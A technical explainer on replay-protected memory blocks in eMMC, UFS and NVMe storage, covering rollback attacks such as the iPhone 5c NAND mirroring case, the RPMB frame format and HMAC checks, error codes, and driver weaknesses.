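# Replay-Protected Memory Blocks in eMMC, UFS and NVMe Storage

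## Why old data is a threat and what replay-protected storage adds

A replay-protected memory block (RPMB) is a small area inside a flash storage device that accepts new data only with proof that the sender holds a particular secret key. It also counts every write it accepts. Manufacturers build it into eMMC chips, which combine flash memory and its controller in one package and serve as the main storage of many phones, cars and connected devices. UFS and NVMe, two faster kinds of storage, also have it. Its narrow purpose is to let a processor detect that someone has replaced its stored data with an older copy, which encryption alone would not reveal.

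### Putting back an old copy

A phone's passcode counter provides a simple example of the attack. The iPhone 5c made its user wait after repeated wrong passcodes, about five seconds at first and eventually an hour, and owners could set it to erase everything after ten consecutive failures. The phone stored its count of failures in a flash chip beside the processor. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, described how he unsoldered that chip, wired it to a connector and copied its 8 gigabytes onto a spare. He then typed six wrong passcodes, switched the phone off, moved the chip to a test board, restored the changed blocks from the copy and returned the chip to the phone. The phone started with the old count and allowed six more guesses.

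One round took about 90 seconds. At that pace, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes takes about 40 hours, or about 20 if the attacker prepares clones of the chip in advance and swaps them in. The parts cost less than 100 dollars. In March of the same year, when the FBI was trying to open a suspect's iPhone 5c, its director had told reporters that the method did not work.

Apple had encrypted the data on that chip. The iPhone derives its decryption key from the passcode and a second key, which is fixed in the main processor and can't be read by any software. An attacker therefore cannot copy the flash to a fast computer and guess the passcode there, because every guess has to go through the one processor that holds the fixed key. Skorobogatov put back bytes that the phone itself had written, so he could leave that defence intact and never needed to decrypt the flash or forge anything in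 it.

Authenticating the tally as well as encrypting it would not stop an attacker from restoring an old copy. The usual tool for authentication is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check a message by recomputing its MAC, but nobody without the key can produce a valid one. If the phone stores a MAC beside its tally, an attacker who changes a six to a zero fails because he cannot compute the MAC for zero. But if on Tuesday he restores Monday's tally along with Monday's MAC, the two match. The check depends only on the stored data and the key, and both are the same as on Monday, so it gives the same result however strong the cryptography is.

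### Integrity and freshness

The phone lacked a separate property, which Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Augmentation Package* (2020) calls data freshness. The package is a set of evaluation requirements for secure chips that keep their data in outside memory. Data is fresh if it results from the last change that the secure chip made. Integrity means that nobody without the key has altered the data, so data can have integrity even after the key's holder has replaced it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on cloud storage, calls this dangerous case "authentic yet stale".

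An attacker can violate freshness at the memory or on the wires that lead to it. In a rollback, he copies the memory's contents and writes the copy back after the processor has updated the memory, as in the iPhone case. In a replay, he records a message and sends it again. He might answer today's read command with last week's reply, or repeat an old write command so that the memory overwrites new data with old. Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC* compares this to recording the radio signal of a garage remote and playing it back later to open the door. Eurosmart treats cloning, in which the attacker moves one device's memory contents into another device, as a different threat. Binding data to a single device prevents cloning, but does not by itself stop an attacker from restoring that device's own old data.

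An attacker who can restore old firmware can also bring back a security hole that the maker has already fixed, and the old firmware will still carry the maker's valid signature. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) gives the example of a cloud operator who looks at sensitive data and then rolls back the audit system to hide it. Any log whose keeper has a motive to shorten it has the same weakness, including a log of what an AI chip has computed.

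To detect an old copy, the processor must compare it with a value that changes whenever the data changes and that an attacker cannot set back. The standard choice is a monotonic counter, which only goes up. In the scheme that Burke and colleagues describe, software hashes all the data to be protected into one short digest, joins the digest to the current counter value, signs the result and stores it on the untrusted disk. When the software reads the record back, it checks the signature and then compares the counter value in the record with the counter's current value, which will be higher if an attacker has restored an old record.

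This comparison can make an accident look like an attack. CRISP, which Hartono and colleagues built on this principle, saves its new record before advancing the counter. If the program crashes between the two steps, the numbers no longer match and the program will not start again.

If the counter sits on a separate chip, an attacker can also replay one of its old replies without altering the counter. To prevent this, the processor sends a nonce, a random number that it picks afresh for each request. The counter chip includes the nonce in its reply and computes the MAC over both the count and the nonce, so a recorded reply contains the wrong nonce. The counter itself protects write commands. Each command carries the current count under its MAC, and the count increases once the chip accepts a write, so the chip rejects a recorded command. An RPMB combines these mechanisms with storage for the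 data itself and uses a fixed message format.

### Why the processor keeps its state on another chip

None of this would be necessary if the processor had its own rewritable memory that kept its contents without power, but chips made on advanced processes usually don't. Older microcontrollers carry NOR flash on the die. According to EEJournal, NOR flash stopped shrinking at 28 nanometres, the last generation with flat transistors, and no NOR flash cell exists for the upright "FinFET" transistors of later generations. Combining flat flash cells with FinFET logic on one chip makes no economic sense because the whole chip must then go through the expensive process. STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6* describes a typical result, a 16-nanometre microcontroller whose only on-chip nonvolatile memory is 1.5 kilobytes of fuses. A burned fuse can't be restored, so a counter that used one fuse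 per step would exhaust all 1.5 kilobytes after about 12,000 steps. *Is the World Ready for New Memories?* (Handy and Coughlin, 2025) lists the alternatives: flash outside the chip, a separate flash die in the same package, which is still expensive, or newer memory types such as magnetic RAM. Some advanced chips already use magnetic RAM. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reports 16-nanometre automotive chips from TSMC and NXP with magnetic memory on the die, and *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) describes an 8-nanometre version developed for cars. A designer can also use a coin-cell battery to power a small amount of ordinary memory, an option that the STMicroelectronics chip supports.

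Fuses do suit a value that never needs to change, such as a secret. The STMicroelectronics chip leaves the factory with a 256-bit hardware unique key in its fuses. Software can never read this key directly, but it can have the chip use the key to encrypt data for storage in external flash, and only the same chip can decrypt that data. The fixed key in the iPhone's processor served a similar purpose. A hardware unique key thus solves the cloning problem and keeps the data secret, but it does not ensure that the data is fresh, because the same key decrypts old data as well as new.

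The same gap affects a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. In Arm's version, TrustZone, the processor switches between a "secure world" and a "normal world". It always starts in the secure world, where the firmware reserves some memory for trusted code, and then switches to the normal world, which runs Linux, Android or Windows. Designers of trusted code assume that an attacker may control everything in the normal world, and the normal world commonly operates the storage. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) found that the TrustZone specification offered no guidance on secure storage. It rejected the obvious workaround, encrypting the trusted code's data and letting the normal world store it, because "encryption cannot prevent rollback attacks".

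Raj and colleagues at Microsoft were building a firmware TPM. A trusted platform module (TPM) holds a computer's keys and releases them only under set conditions, such as when the machine has started the expected software or the user has typed the right PIN. It counts wrong PINs and locks itself after too many. The traditional TPM is a separate chip with its own memory. A firmware TPM is a program in a TEE that does the same job but keeps its state, including the failure count, in external flash. The Microsoft team decided against storing that state in the cloud because a phone would then need a network connection to start. Instead, they required device makers to use eMMC storage with an RPMB, and the design went into millions of Windows phones and tablets.

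Newer products have the same problem. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hello Again* that the firmware TPMs of AMD and Intel, and the one in Microsoft's Pluton security processor, all keep their encrypted state in external flash. On two AMD desktops whose flash had no replay protection, the researchers used the same attack as Skorobogatov had ten years earlier. They wrote back an old image, which also restored the old count of wrong PINs.

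### What an RPMB promises

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added the RPMB to eMMC in version 4.4. Its April 2009 announcement described the RPMB as a portion of memory that the host accesses with a hidden key, to protect important programs or data and to enable copy protection (JEDEC, 2009). SD cards gained the feature much later, in version 9.0 of their specification. The SD Association expects it to be used mainly in products that pair specific cards with specific hosts, because the card and host must share a key (*Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*).

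The block gives whoever holds that key two guarantees. It accepts a write only if the command carries a valid MAC and the current value of the write counter. Its reply to a read carries a MAC over the data and the reader's nonce, which shows that the storage device produced the reply after the request and from its present contents. The counter's range is ample. Hartono and colleagues, comparing counters for their own system, put the limit at about 4.3 billion increments for an RPMB, with each write taking some 20 milliseconds, and at between 300,000 and 1.4 million for a TPM.

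Both guarantees depend on the key staying secret, so a TEE normally holds it. The normal world can relay the messages but cannot compute a MAC. The same key makes and checks MACs, so anyone who can verify a reply could also have forged it. A reply can show the processor that the RPMB's data is current, but it cannot by itself prove anything to an outsider.

Replay-protected storage does not keep its contents secret, though JEDEC's phrase about a hidden key may suggest otherwise. Anyone can send a read request and get the contents, as Fukami and Buurke (2024) note in *Keyless Entry*. The key is needed only for writing and for checking that an answer is genuine, so a device that wants to keep a secret in the block has to encrypt it first.

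The block also doesn't guarantee that the processor can reach it. A hostile operating system can stop relaying messages, and someone with physical access can cut the connection. Raj and colleagues put such denial of service out of scope, as the TPM specification does, but the designer still has to decide what trusted code should do when it gets no response. They faced this question even without an attacker, because during every start-up the firmware unloads its storage drivers before the operating system loads its own. The firmware TPM cannot reach the RPMB during that gap, which is when the user may be typing the PIN that unlocks the disk. An attacker could guess a PIN, cut the power before the failed attempt is recorded in storage, and guess again.

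The solution was to have the TPM write a flag to the RPMB before the gap begins and clear it once storage is available again. If the TPM starts and finds the flag still there, it sets the failure count to its maximum and locks. If it cannot write the flag, it provides no service. An honest user whose tablet restarts at the wrong moment has to wait out the lockout, typically several minutes. That delay seems acceptable, since an attacker could otherwise make uncounted guesses while storage is unavailable.

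The RPMB is small, between 128 kilobytes and 16 megabytes by Prado's account, so devices use it mostly for short values that govern much larger data elsewhere. Devices commonly store a software version number there, compare it with the version they are about to run, and reject anything older. A firmware TPM keeps its count of wrong PINs there. Some chip makers, including NXP, recommend the RPMB for the bootloader's lock state, which determines whether a phone will start an operating system that its maker has not signed, and for the public key that checks such signatures. Neither value is secret, but an attacker who could change either could run his own system on the phone. Processors without nonvolatile memory can also keep such values in a secure element, a separate hardened chip, as PSA Certified suggests for Linux devices, but this adds a component to the board.

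Fukami and Buurke describe another use, in which the phone uses a counter from the RPMB to calculate its encryption key. The phone advances this counter whenever it wipes itself, after a factory reset or too many wrong passwords. An attacker who copied all of the flash before the wipe can still write the copy back, but the phone now derives a different key and can no longer decrypt the user's data.

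## How an eMMC chip authenticates a write

The host, JEDEC's term for the processor's side of the exchange, communicates with the RPMB in 512-byte messages called data frames. Every request and reply has the same layout, and the sender fills unused fields with zeros. The current edition of the eMMC standard, JEDEC's *Embedded Multi-Media Card (e•MMC) Electrical Standard (5.1B)* (2025), defines this frame, but the layout is much older. Aubert's *rpmb.c* (2014), a driver for the U-Boot bootloader, follows version 4.41 of the standard and uses the same fields in the same order.

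### The frame and its MAC

The fields come in this order:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Stuff bytes | 196 | Zeros that pad the frame to 512 bytes |
| Key or MAC | 32 | The authentication key while the host is programming it, otherwise a MAC or zeros |
| Data | 256 | The data to write, or the data that the chip has read |
| Nonce | 16 | A random number from the host, which the chip copies into its reply |
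| Write counter | 4 | The number of authenticated writes that the chip has accepted |
| Address | 2 | The place in the RPMB where the data starts |
| Block count | 2 | The number of 256-byte units to transfer |
| Result | 2 | A code for success or for a type of error |
| Message type | 2 | A code for the kind of request or reply |

A frame is as long as an ordinary eMMC sector but holds only half a sector of data. The RPMB therefore uses addresses in 256-byte units, starting at zero.

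The MAC covers the 284 bytes that follow the MAC field: 256 of data, 16 of nonce, 4 of counter and 8 in the four short fields at the end. JEDEC numbers the bytes backwards from the end of the frame, so the standard gives this range as [283:0]. The MAC doesn't protect the stuff bytes, which carry no information.

Both sides compute the MAC with HMAC-SHA-256, a standard way to turn the hash function SHA-256 into a keyed check. If *K* is the key, extended with zeros from 32 to 64 bytes, and *m* is the 284-byte message, then

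HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here H is SHA-256, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 0x36 and 0x5c, each repeated 64 times. Aubert's driver carries out these two passes. The 32-byte result fills the MAC field.

The MAC also covers the short fields, so an attacker cannot redirect a genuine write to another address or change an error code in a reply to a success code. The message type needs this protection because the chip computes valid MACs for anyone who requests a read, and an attacker might otherwise try to pass off the chip's reply as a write command. The two messages have different type codes, so a MAC made for one is wrong for the other.

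A host can write 256 or 512 bytes in one access, and on some chips 8 kilobytes, which takes 32 frames. When a write takes several frames, the host joins the 284 bytes that the MAC covers in each frame, in order, computes one MAC over the result and places it in the last frame. Every frame repeats the starting address and the total number of half sectors. JEDEC requires the chip to write either all of the new data or none of it, leaving the old data in place.

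### Requests, replies and error codes

The host transfers RPMB frames with the same commands it uses for ordinary data. It selects the RPMB as the active partition (CMD6), sets the number of blocks to transfer (CMD23) and sends its frame as a block write (CMD25). It then fetches the chip's reply as a block read (CMD18). Even a request to read the RPMB is therefore sent as a block write. The chip ignores the address in the block read and write commands and uses the one inside the frame.

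The message types are as follows, with the fields that matter for security:

| Exchange | Request code | Reply code | Request contains | Reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program the key | 0x0001 | 0x0100 | The key itself | No MAC |
| Read the counter | 0x0002 | 0x0200 | Nonce | MAC, nonce, counter |
| Write data | 0x0003 | 0x0300 | MAC, counter | MAC, counter |
| Read data | 0x0004 | 0x0400 | Nonce | MAC, nonce |
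| Fetch the result of a write | 0x0005 | That of the write | Neither | As for the write |
| Write device configuration | 0x0006 | 0x0600 | MAC, counter | MAC, counter |
| Read device configuration | 0x0007 | 0x0700 | Nonce | MAC, nonce |

The device configuration consists of two registers that control the chip's secure write-protect mode. A write to these registers goes through the same MAC and counter checks as a data write and advances the same counter. Aubert's driver was written for the older standard and has no codes for them.

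Each reply includes one of eight results:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0x0000 | Success |
| 0x0001 | General failure, such as a wrong block count or an invalid sequence of commands |
| 0x0002 | Authentication failure: the MAC does not match |
| 0x0003 | Counter failure: the counter values do not match |
| 0x0004 | Address failure: out of range or wrongly aligned |
| 0x0005 | Write failure |
| 0x0006 | Read failure |
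| 0x0007 | The chip has no authentication key yet |

If a write request has more than one error, the chip reports the first one it finds, so the order of its checks affects what a host can determine from the error code.

### Programming the key

A new chip has no key, and its counter is at zero. It responds to any read or write with 0x0007, a code it can never return once it has a key. NXP's *i.MX RT eMMC RPMB Enablement* (2023), a guide for developers who use the company's microcontrollers, recommends trying a read first and looking for this code, to confirm that the connection works before programming the key, which is irreversible.

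The host programs the 32-byte key by sending it unencrypted in the field that otherwise holds the MAC. The two sides do not yet share a secret, so the host cannot encrypt the key or authenticate the frame, and the chip has no way to verify the sender. The chip accepts the first key it receives. Anyone who records the traffic at that moment can later forge both the host's write commands and the chip's replies.

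JEDEC requires the key to be programmed in a secure environment, such as the manufacturer's production line. *Exploiting RPMB authentication* (2024) describes how phone makers program the key into both the phone and its eMMC chip before the phone leaves the factory. The protocol's later security depends on nobody intercepting the key during this step, and a user or auditor cannot tell from a frame whether someone did.

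After sending the key, the host requests the result. The chip can report success, a write failure (0x0005) or a general failure (0x0001), but this reply has zeros in place of a MAC, so the host can't verify it. The host can then read the counter. If the MAC on the counter reply is correct, the chip must hold the same key.

Once the key is programmed, nobody can read, erase or overwrite it through the RPMB commands. TamaGo's *Package rpmb*, part of a framework for running Go programs on Arm processors without an operating system, therefore includes a warning with its key-programming function. A host that loses its copy of the key can never write to the block again, and the owner would have to replace the chip.

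The host needs somewhere safe to keep the authentication key, even though it uses the RPMB because it lacks secure storage. NXP's sample code offers two methods. A developer can set a fixed key in the program and take responsibility for storing it safely, or have the processor's cryptographic module generate a random key and wrap it in an encrypted package that the module later opens. A trusted execution environment can also recompute the key from the hardware unique key when needed.

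### Writing data

A write command must contain the current counter value, so a host that does not know it first sends a counter-read request with a fresh nonce and no MAC. The chip returns the counter value, a copy of the nonce and a MAC over both. If it cannot read its counter, it returns 0x0006, and for other faults it returns 0x0001. The host recomputes the MAC and compares the returned nonce with the one it sent.

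The host needs those checks even though the chip rejects any write with the wrong count, because an attacker who can forge the counter reply could prepare a rollback. Suppose the counter stands at 41 and the attacker tells the host that it stands at 100. The host then produces a valid write command for count 100, which the attacker keeps. Once later writes have brought the chip's counter to 100, the attacker delivers the command, and the chip replaces current data with old data.

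Aubert's driver has this weakness because it takes the counter value from the reply without checking the MAC and never fills in the nonce. TamaGo lets the programmer choose whether to authenticate each counter read.

With the count in hand, the host fills in the data, the address, the number of half sectors and the message type. It leaves the nonce and result fields at zero, computes the MAC over the last 284 bytes and sends the frame. The chip then makes four checks in a fixed order:

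1. Has the write counter reached its maximum? If so, the chip returns 0x0085, a write failure with an added mark for the exhausted counter.
2. Is the address within range and properly aligned? If not, it returns 0x0004.
3. Does the MAC in the frame equal the one that the chip computes with its own key? If not, it returns 0x0002.
4. Does the count in the frame equal the chip's own count? If not, it returns 0x0003.

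In all four cases the chip does not change its stored data. If the frame passes, the chip stores the new data and raises the counter by one. If a fault occurs during this step, the result code is 0x0005, or 0x0001 if no other code fits.

The chip compares the counter only if the frame's MAC is correct. Code 0x0003 therefore means that the frame came from someone with the key but had the wrong count, while 0x0002 indicates a wrong key or an altered frame. Under JEDEC's rule, the frame's count must equal the chip's, so a count that is too high also fails. Prado instead describes the chip as checking that the counter has increased.

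One counter serves the entire block, so a successful write to any address invalidates every earlier write command for every address. This helps security, but two programs sharing an RPMB have to coordinate, because a write by one makes the other's stored count out of date. Each successful write advances the counter by one, whether it contains one frame or 32. Refused writes do not advance it, so an attacker without the key cannot use up the counter by sending invalid writes.

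An eMMC chip reports a general status after every command, but JEDEC excludes the outcome of an authenticated write from that status. To learn whether the chip accepted its data, the host has to send another frame, with the message type 0x0005 and zeros everywhere else, and then fetch the reply. The reply contains the result, the address, the new counter value and a MAC. The request has no MAC, and the chip returns the result of the most recent programming operation regardless of who sent the request.

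### Reading data

A read takes only a request and a reply. The host sends the address and a fresh nonce, and the chip checks that the address is in range. The chip then returns the data, the address, the number of half sectors, a copy of the nonce, the result and a MAC over all of them. The counter field stays at zero, so a host that needs both the data and the current count must make two requests. On failure, the result is 0x0004 for a bad address, 0x0006 if the chip could not fetch the data, 0x0002 if it could not calculate the MAC, or 0x0001 for some other fault.

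The chip takes the number of half sectors to read from CMD23, the command that comes before the block read, rather than from the request frame, so the host should check the count in the reply. JEDEC notes that this design is intentional and that other storage standards may differ.

Anyone can read the block because a read request has no MAC, so the chip cannot check whether the sender holds the key. JEDEC describes the data as accessible only through "successfully authenticated" reads and writes, but for reads, only the reply is authenticated.

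Prado demonstrated this on a small Linux board. He programmed a random key, then wrote 256 bytes, which raised the counter from 0 to 1. He read the data back with the key and again without it, and got the same text both times. When he supplied a wrong key, the tool reported a MAC mismatch. But the tool runs on the host, and the chip had already released the data before the tool compared the MACs.

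Because anyone can send the chip a read request without the key, the host's nonces must be unpredictable as well as new. An attacker can send a read request with any nonce and keep the reply, which has a genuine MAC. If he can predict a nonce that the host will use next week, he can collect the matching reply today and present it then.

Aubert's driver checks the MAC on data it reads if the caller supplies the key, but it uses a nonce of sixteen zero bytes for every request. An attacker could read the block with a zero nonce, save the reply and return it after the data has changed, and the driver would accept it as current. The driver also does not compare the address in the reply with the one it requested, so it would accept a saved reply for another address. The chip follows the protocol, but it cannot check whether a host's nonces are random or whether the host examines the reply.

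### A worked example

Suppose a phone stores its count of wrong passcode attempts in half sector 16 of the RPMB. The count is 2, and the write counter is 41. An attacker has attached a circuit to the wires between the processor and the eMMC chip, and can record and replace the data sent over them.

The phone reads the count while it is still 2. Its request contains a random nonce that begins with the bytes 9F 04. The chip replies with the count, the same nonce and a MAC, and the attacker saves this reply.

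The user then enters a third wrong passcode. The phone prepares a write frame with message type 0x0003, address 0x0010, one half sector, counter value 41 (0x00000029) and the new count of 3 wrong passcodes. It computes the MAC and sends the frame, which the attacker also saves. The chip finds that its counter has not run out, the address exists, the MAC is correct and the frame's counter value matches its own, 41. It stores the new count and increases its counter to 42.

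The phone requests the result. The reply has message type 0x0300, result 0x0000, address 0x0010 and counter value 42 (0x0000002A). The phone verifies the MAC and confirms that the counter value is one more than the value it sent.

Now the attacker sends the saved write frame again. Its MAC is still correct, because neither the frame nor the key has changed. But the frame contains the counter value 41 and the chip's write counter is now at 42, so the chip rejects the frame with 0x0003. If the attacker changes 41 to 42 in the frame, the MAC no longer matches and the chip returns 0x0002 instead. Even if the chip had accepted the frame at this point, it would only have stored the same 3 again. The attacker would gain more by replaying the frame after the stored count had risen to 8 or 9, but the chip would still reject it, because the write counter never returns to 41.

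The attacker can also try replaying one of the chip's replies to the phone. When the phone restarts, it requests its count of wrong passcodes and includes a new nonce, which begins with 3B E1. The attacker blocks the chip's reply and sends one he saved earlier, in which the count is 2 and the nonce begins with 9F 04. The MAC is correct because the chip produced the saved reply, but the phone rejects it because the nonces don't match. If the attacker replaces the old nonce with the new one, the MAC check fails.

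### The answer to a write has no nonce

The write counter protects the chip from replayed write commands, and the nonce protects the host from old replies to its reads. The reply to a write also goes to the host, but it carries no nonce. JEDEC's frame layouts fill the nonce field with zeros in the write command, the request for its result, and the reply. Aubert's driver matches these layouts, building the result request by clearing the whole frame and setting only the message type.

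The host has to judge the age of this reply by its counter value, which works reasonably well for a successful write. The counter reaches 42 only once in the chip's life, so any success reply saved from an earlier write will contain a lower value. TamaGo's write function returns an error unless the reply's counter is exactly one higher than the request's. Aubert's driver checks only the reply's message type and result code, not the counter or the MAC, so an attacker with access to the wires could forge a success reply.

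A failure response is harder to match to a particular write. A refused write does not change the counter, so a second refusal at the same address may be identical to the first, including the MAC. The host then cannot tell whether the response is for the write it has just sent or an earlier one.

Another limitation of the success reply is that its data field is empty. The reply confirms that an authenticated write to address 16 brought the counter to 42, but not which data the chip stored there. This is unambiguous if the host has only ever produced one write frame for that address and count 41, but if it has produced two with different data, the reply could refer to either. CERT/CC warned in *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (2020) that an attacker with physical access can exploit these properties to mislead the host about what the chip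 has stored.

A host can check what the chip stored by reading the data back with a fresh nonce, because the reply to a read contains the data. This requires another exchange and shows only what the chip held when it replied.

### The limits on size and on the number of writes

The 16-bit address field can represent 65,536 values, each referring to 256 bytes, so it can address 16 megabytes (16,777,216 bytes). A one-byte register on the chip gives the size of the RPMB as a multiple of 128 kilobytes. On Prado's board the value was 32, which gives 4 megabytes. The register can hold values up to 255, but JEDEC reserves those above 128 because the frame could not address the additional space.

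Kiszka, in *[PATCH v6 0/6] sd*, added an RPMB to the eMMC model in QEMU, a program that imitates hardware so developers can test software without it. His code also finds the data by multiplying the address by the block length. The emulated key and counter do not survive a restart of QEMU. Kiszka considered that acceptable for most tests, but a real chip that lost its counter would accept old write commands again.

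The 32-bit write counter starts at zero and stops at 4,294,967,295 (0xFFFFFFFF). JEDEC does not let it wrap around to zero, because an attacker could then replay each saved write command when the counter reached that command's value again. The counter stays at its maximum permanently, and the chip refuses all further authenticated writes with result code 0x0085.

Reads still work after the write counter is exhausted. The chip adds 0x80 to its result codes to mark this condition, so a successful read returns 0x0080 instead of 0x0000. Software has to expect this. Aubert's driver treats any nonzero result as an error, so it would abandon even successful reads on such a chip, and the data would appear lost.

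Few devices will reach the write counter's limit. At about 20 milliseconds per write, the figure Hartono and colleagues used, a host would have to write continuously for about two years and nine months. At one write per second, the counter would last 136 years. An attacker can't speed this up without the key or control of software that has it. But the designer of a program that records every small event in the RPMB needs to calculate whether its writes will fit within the limit.

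A block can also become read-only much sooner. The eMMC standard has ordinary write-protect bits that apply to the whole chip, including the RPMB, and one of them is permanent. JEDEC recommends that hosts disable the protection modes they do not need, in case someone sets one by accident or on purpose.

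## What changes in UFS and NVMe

In UFS and NVMe, as in eMMC, the host programs a key once, each write command carries a MAC and the current count, and each read request carries a nonce. Both standards use different commands from eMMC to send these messages, and both let one device hold several independent keys. NVMe also has its own frame layout, so software written for an eMMC chip must be changed to work with an NVMe drive.

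### UFS regions

Universal Flash Storage (UFS) is JEDEC's faster alternative to eMMC for devices such as phones and cars. A UFS device divides its storage into logical units, which the host addresses as if they were separate disks, and reserves one special unit for the RPMB. The host accesses this unit with two commands from SCSI, a long-established command set for disk drives. Security Protocol Out sends a message to the device, and Security Protocol In fetches one from it.

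Programs that share an eMMC chip's RPMB must share its one key and write counter, but a UFS device can split its RPMB into several regions. Each region has its own write counter and, as Synopsys' *Maximizing UFS 4.0 Authentication with Advanced RPMB* (2022) explains, its own key. A phone maker could give one region to the TEE and another to a separate security chip. A write by one would not put the other's count out of date, and a leaked key would expose only one region.

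In the original UFS procedure, the host uses the same 512-byte frame as eMMC and places it in the data part of a command. To program a key, the host sends the key with one Out command, requests the result with a second, and collects the reply with an In command. A data write takes the same three steps, while a counter read takes two.

### Advanced RPMB in UFS 4.0

JEDEC introduced a more compact format, Advanced RPMB, in UFS 4.0. StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC Published JESD220F* (2022) reported the standard's publication in August 2022. UFS sends every command and response in a packet, and version 4.0 allows that packet to have an extra header. Advanced RPMB puts the security fields in the extra header and sends the data separately.

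Huo (2022), in *[PATCH v3 7/7] ufs*, added the format to Linux, and his code shows the layout of the 64-byte header. The first 4 bytes contain the header's length and type, and the last 32 contain the MAC, or the key during programming. The 28 bytes between them contain the message type (2 bytes), nonce (16), write counter (4), address or unit number (2), block count (2) and result (2). These fields have the same widths as in eMMC, but without eMMC's 196 bytes of padding.

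The device returns its answer in the extra header of the response packet, so each operation takes only one command. Huo also notes that one command can carry more than 4 kilobytes of data, compared with 256 bytes in a single transfer of the old format. Sending 4 kilobytes in the old format takes 16 frames totalling 8 kilobytes, half of which is padding and header fields. Advanced RPMB sends the same 4 kilobytes with one 64-byte header.

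Huo, in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] UFS Advanced RPMB*, mentions better atomic operation as well as speed, meaning that other commands cannot come between the parts of one operation. With the older three-step write, a second program could write to the same region between the first program's write and its request for the result, and the first program might then receive the result of the second's write. Advanced RPMB has no separate result request, and Huo's driver rejects one if a program tries to send it. An attacker on the wires can still block or replace a response, so the host still has to check the MAC and the counter.

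The key's holder can also allow or block writes to protected parts of the main storage, using two message types that write and read a secure configuration. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020) calls this feature Secure Write Protect Configuration and notes that only some devices have it. Huo's code lists two more message types that eMMC lacks. One starts a purge, which erases leftover copies of old data from the flash, and the other checks the purge's progress.

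Advanced RPMB is not always available. Before using it, the Linux driver checks that the processor's UFS controller follows version 4.0 or later and can handle the extra header, and that the storage device has the feature switched on. If any check fails, the driver returns an error.

JEDEC published UFS 5.0 in February 2026, and its announcement mentions no change to the RPMB. The announcement does list inline hashing, a check in the storage path that detects corrupted or altered data. This check alone would not detect a rollback.

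### NVMe commands and targets

NVMe is the usual interface for solid-state drives in laptops and servers. The industry group NVM Express maintains it separately from JEDEC's standards. Revision 2.0e of the NVMe base specification describes the RPMB (NVM Express, 2024). By August 2025 the specification had reached revision 2.3, according to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2025* (2025).

The host uses two commands, Security Send and Security Receive, which can carry messages for any security protocol. A data write again takes three steps: one Security Send for the data, a second to request the result, and a Security Receive to collect it. As with eMMC, the ordinary command status does not show the outcome, because the drive reports the first command as successfully completed even if it has refused the write.

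An NVMe drive can have up to seven RPMBs, called targets and numbered 0 to 6. Each has its own key, a 32-bit write counter and a data area of between 128 kilobytes and 32 megabytes. The host can have requests to several targets in progress at once. Targets are separate from the drive's namespaces, the volumes that hold ordinary data. If a drive has several controllers, they may share targets.

The NVMe frame begins with a 256-byte header, followed by the data in 512-byte sectors. The address and sector count take four bytes each, twice as many as in eMMC. For a read, the host puts the sector count in the request, whereas an eMMC host sets it with an earlier command. The MAC covers the last 33 bytes of the header and all the data. Those 33 bytes include the target number, so an attacker cannot redirect a write from one target to another even if the host has given both the same key.

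The header also has room for MACs of different lengths. Each drive reports which authentication method it uses, but revision 2.0e describes the calculation only for HMAC-SHA-256. According to ManKier's *nvme_id_ctrl_rpmbs* (2024), the same report gives the number of targets, their size and how much data one command can transfer.

These differences have caused trouble for software. In OASIS's *virtio-rpmb*, a 2020 mailing-list discussion about offering an RPMB to virtual machines, a contributor described trying to add NVMe to a draft written for JEDEC's format. The reviewers rejected the addition, partly because the two formats store the bytes of a number in different orders.

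### The configuration block and boot code

Target 0 also has a 512-byte device configuration block, which holds settings for the drive. NVM Express has so far assigned only the block's first three bytes.

The first two bytes concern boot partitions, small areas from which a computer can load its first code before it has fully set up the drive. Malicious software that replaced this code could run at every start, before the operating system and its defences. The first byte permanently turns on protection for the boot partitions, and the second locks or unlocks each of the two partitions. Changing either byte requires a write with a valid MAC, so an attacker who controls the operating system but lacks the key cannot unlock the partitions. A legitimate update unlocks a partition, replaces its code and locks the partition again.

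The third byte controls whether the drive accepts commands that make a namespace read-only, either permanently or until the next power cycle. Both permissions lapse whenever the drive restarts. A program without the key therefore cannot make a namespace permanently read-only on a drive with this control. eMMC hosts have to handle that risk by disabling the protection modes they do not need.

In NVMe, the configuration block has its own write counter, separate from the one for target 0's data, whereas in eMMC configuration writes and data writes advance the same counter. For a data write, the NVMe specification requires the drive to check the MAC and then compare the frame's count with its own. For a configuration write, the host must include the current count, but the steps listed for the drive include only the MAC check. A drive that followed only those steps would let an attacker record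 an unlock command and replay it later. This is probably an omission in the text, since the count would serve no purpose without a comparison, but a buyer who relies on the lock should test whether the drive rejects a replayed configuration write.

NVM Express later made boot protection less dependent on the RPMB. Previously, a drive with both boot partitions and an RPMB had to support locking the partitions through the RPMB. Revision 2.1 added a way to lock them with the ordinary Set Features command and made the RPMB method optional for drives that support the new one (NVM Express, 2024). The new method includes a lock that lasts until the next power cycle. Firmware can set this lock before the operating system starts, so that later software cannot change the boot partitions. The lock doesn't need a shared secret key, as the RPMB method does, but the firmware must set it at every start.

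### How common it is in NVMe drives

RPMB is optional in NVMe, and the limited public evidence suggests that many drives lack it. The contributor to the OASIS discussion wrote in June 2020 that most NVMe drives on the market did not support it. In *Which Intel's SSD supports RPMB as part of NVMe 1.2?*, Yaniv_N_Intel reported that Intel's 600p consumer drive had no RPMB and asked which Intel drives did. Intel's support staff found no information about RPMB in any of the company's current drives.

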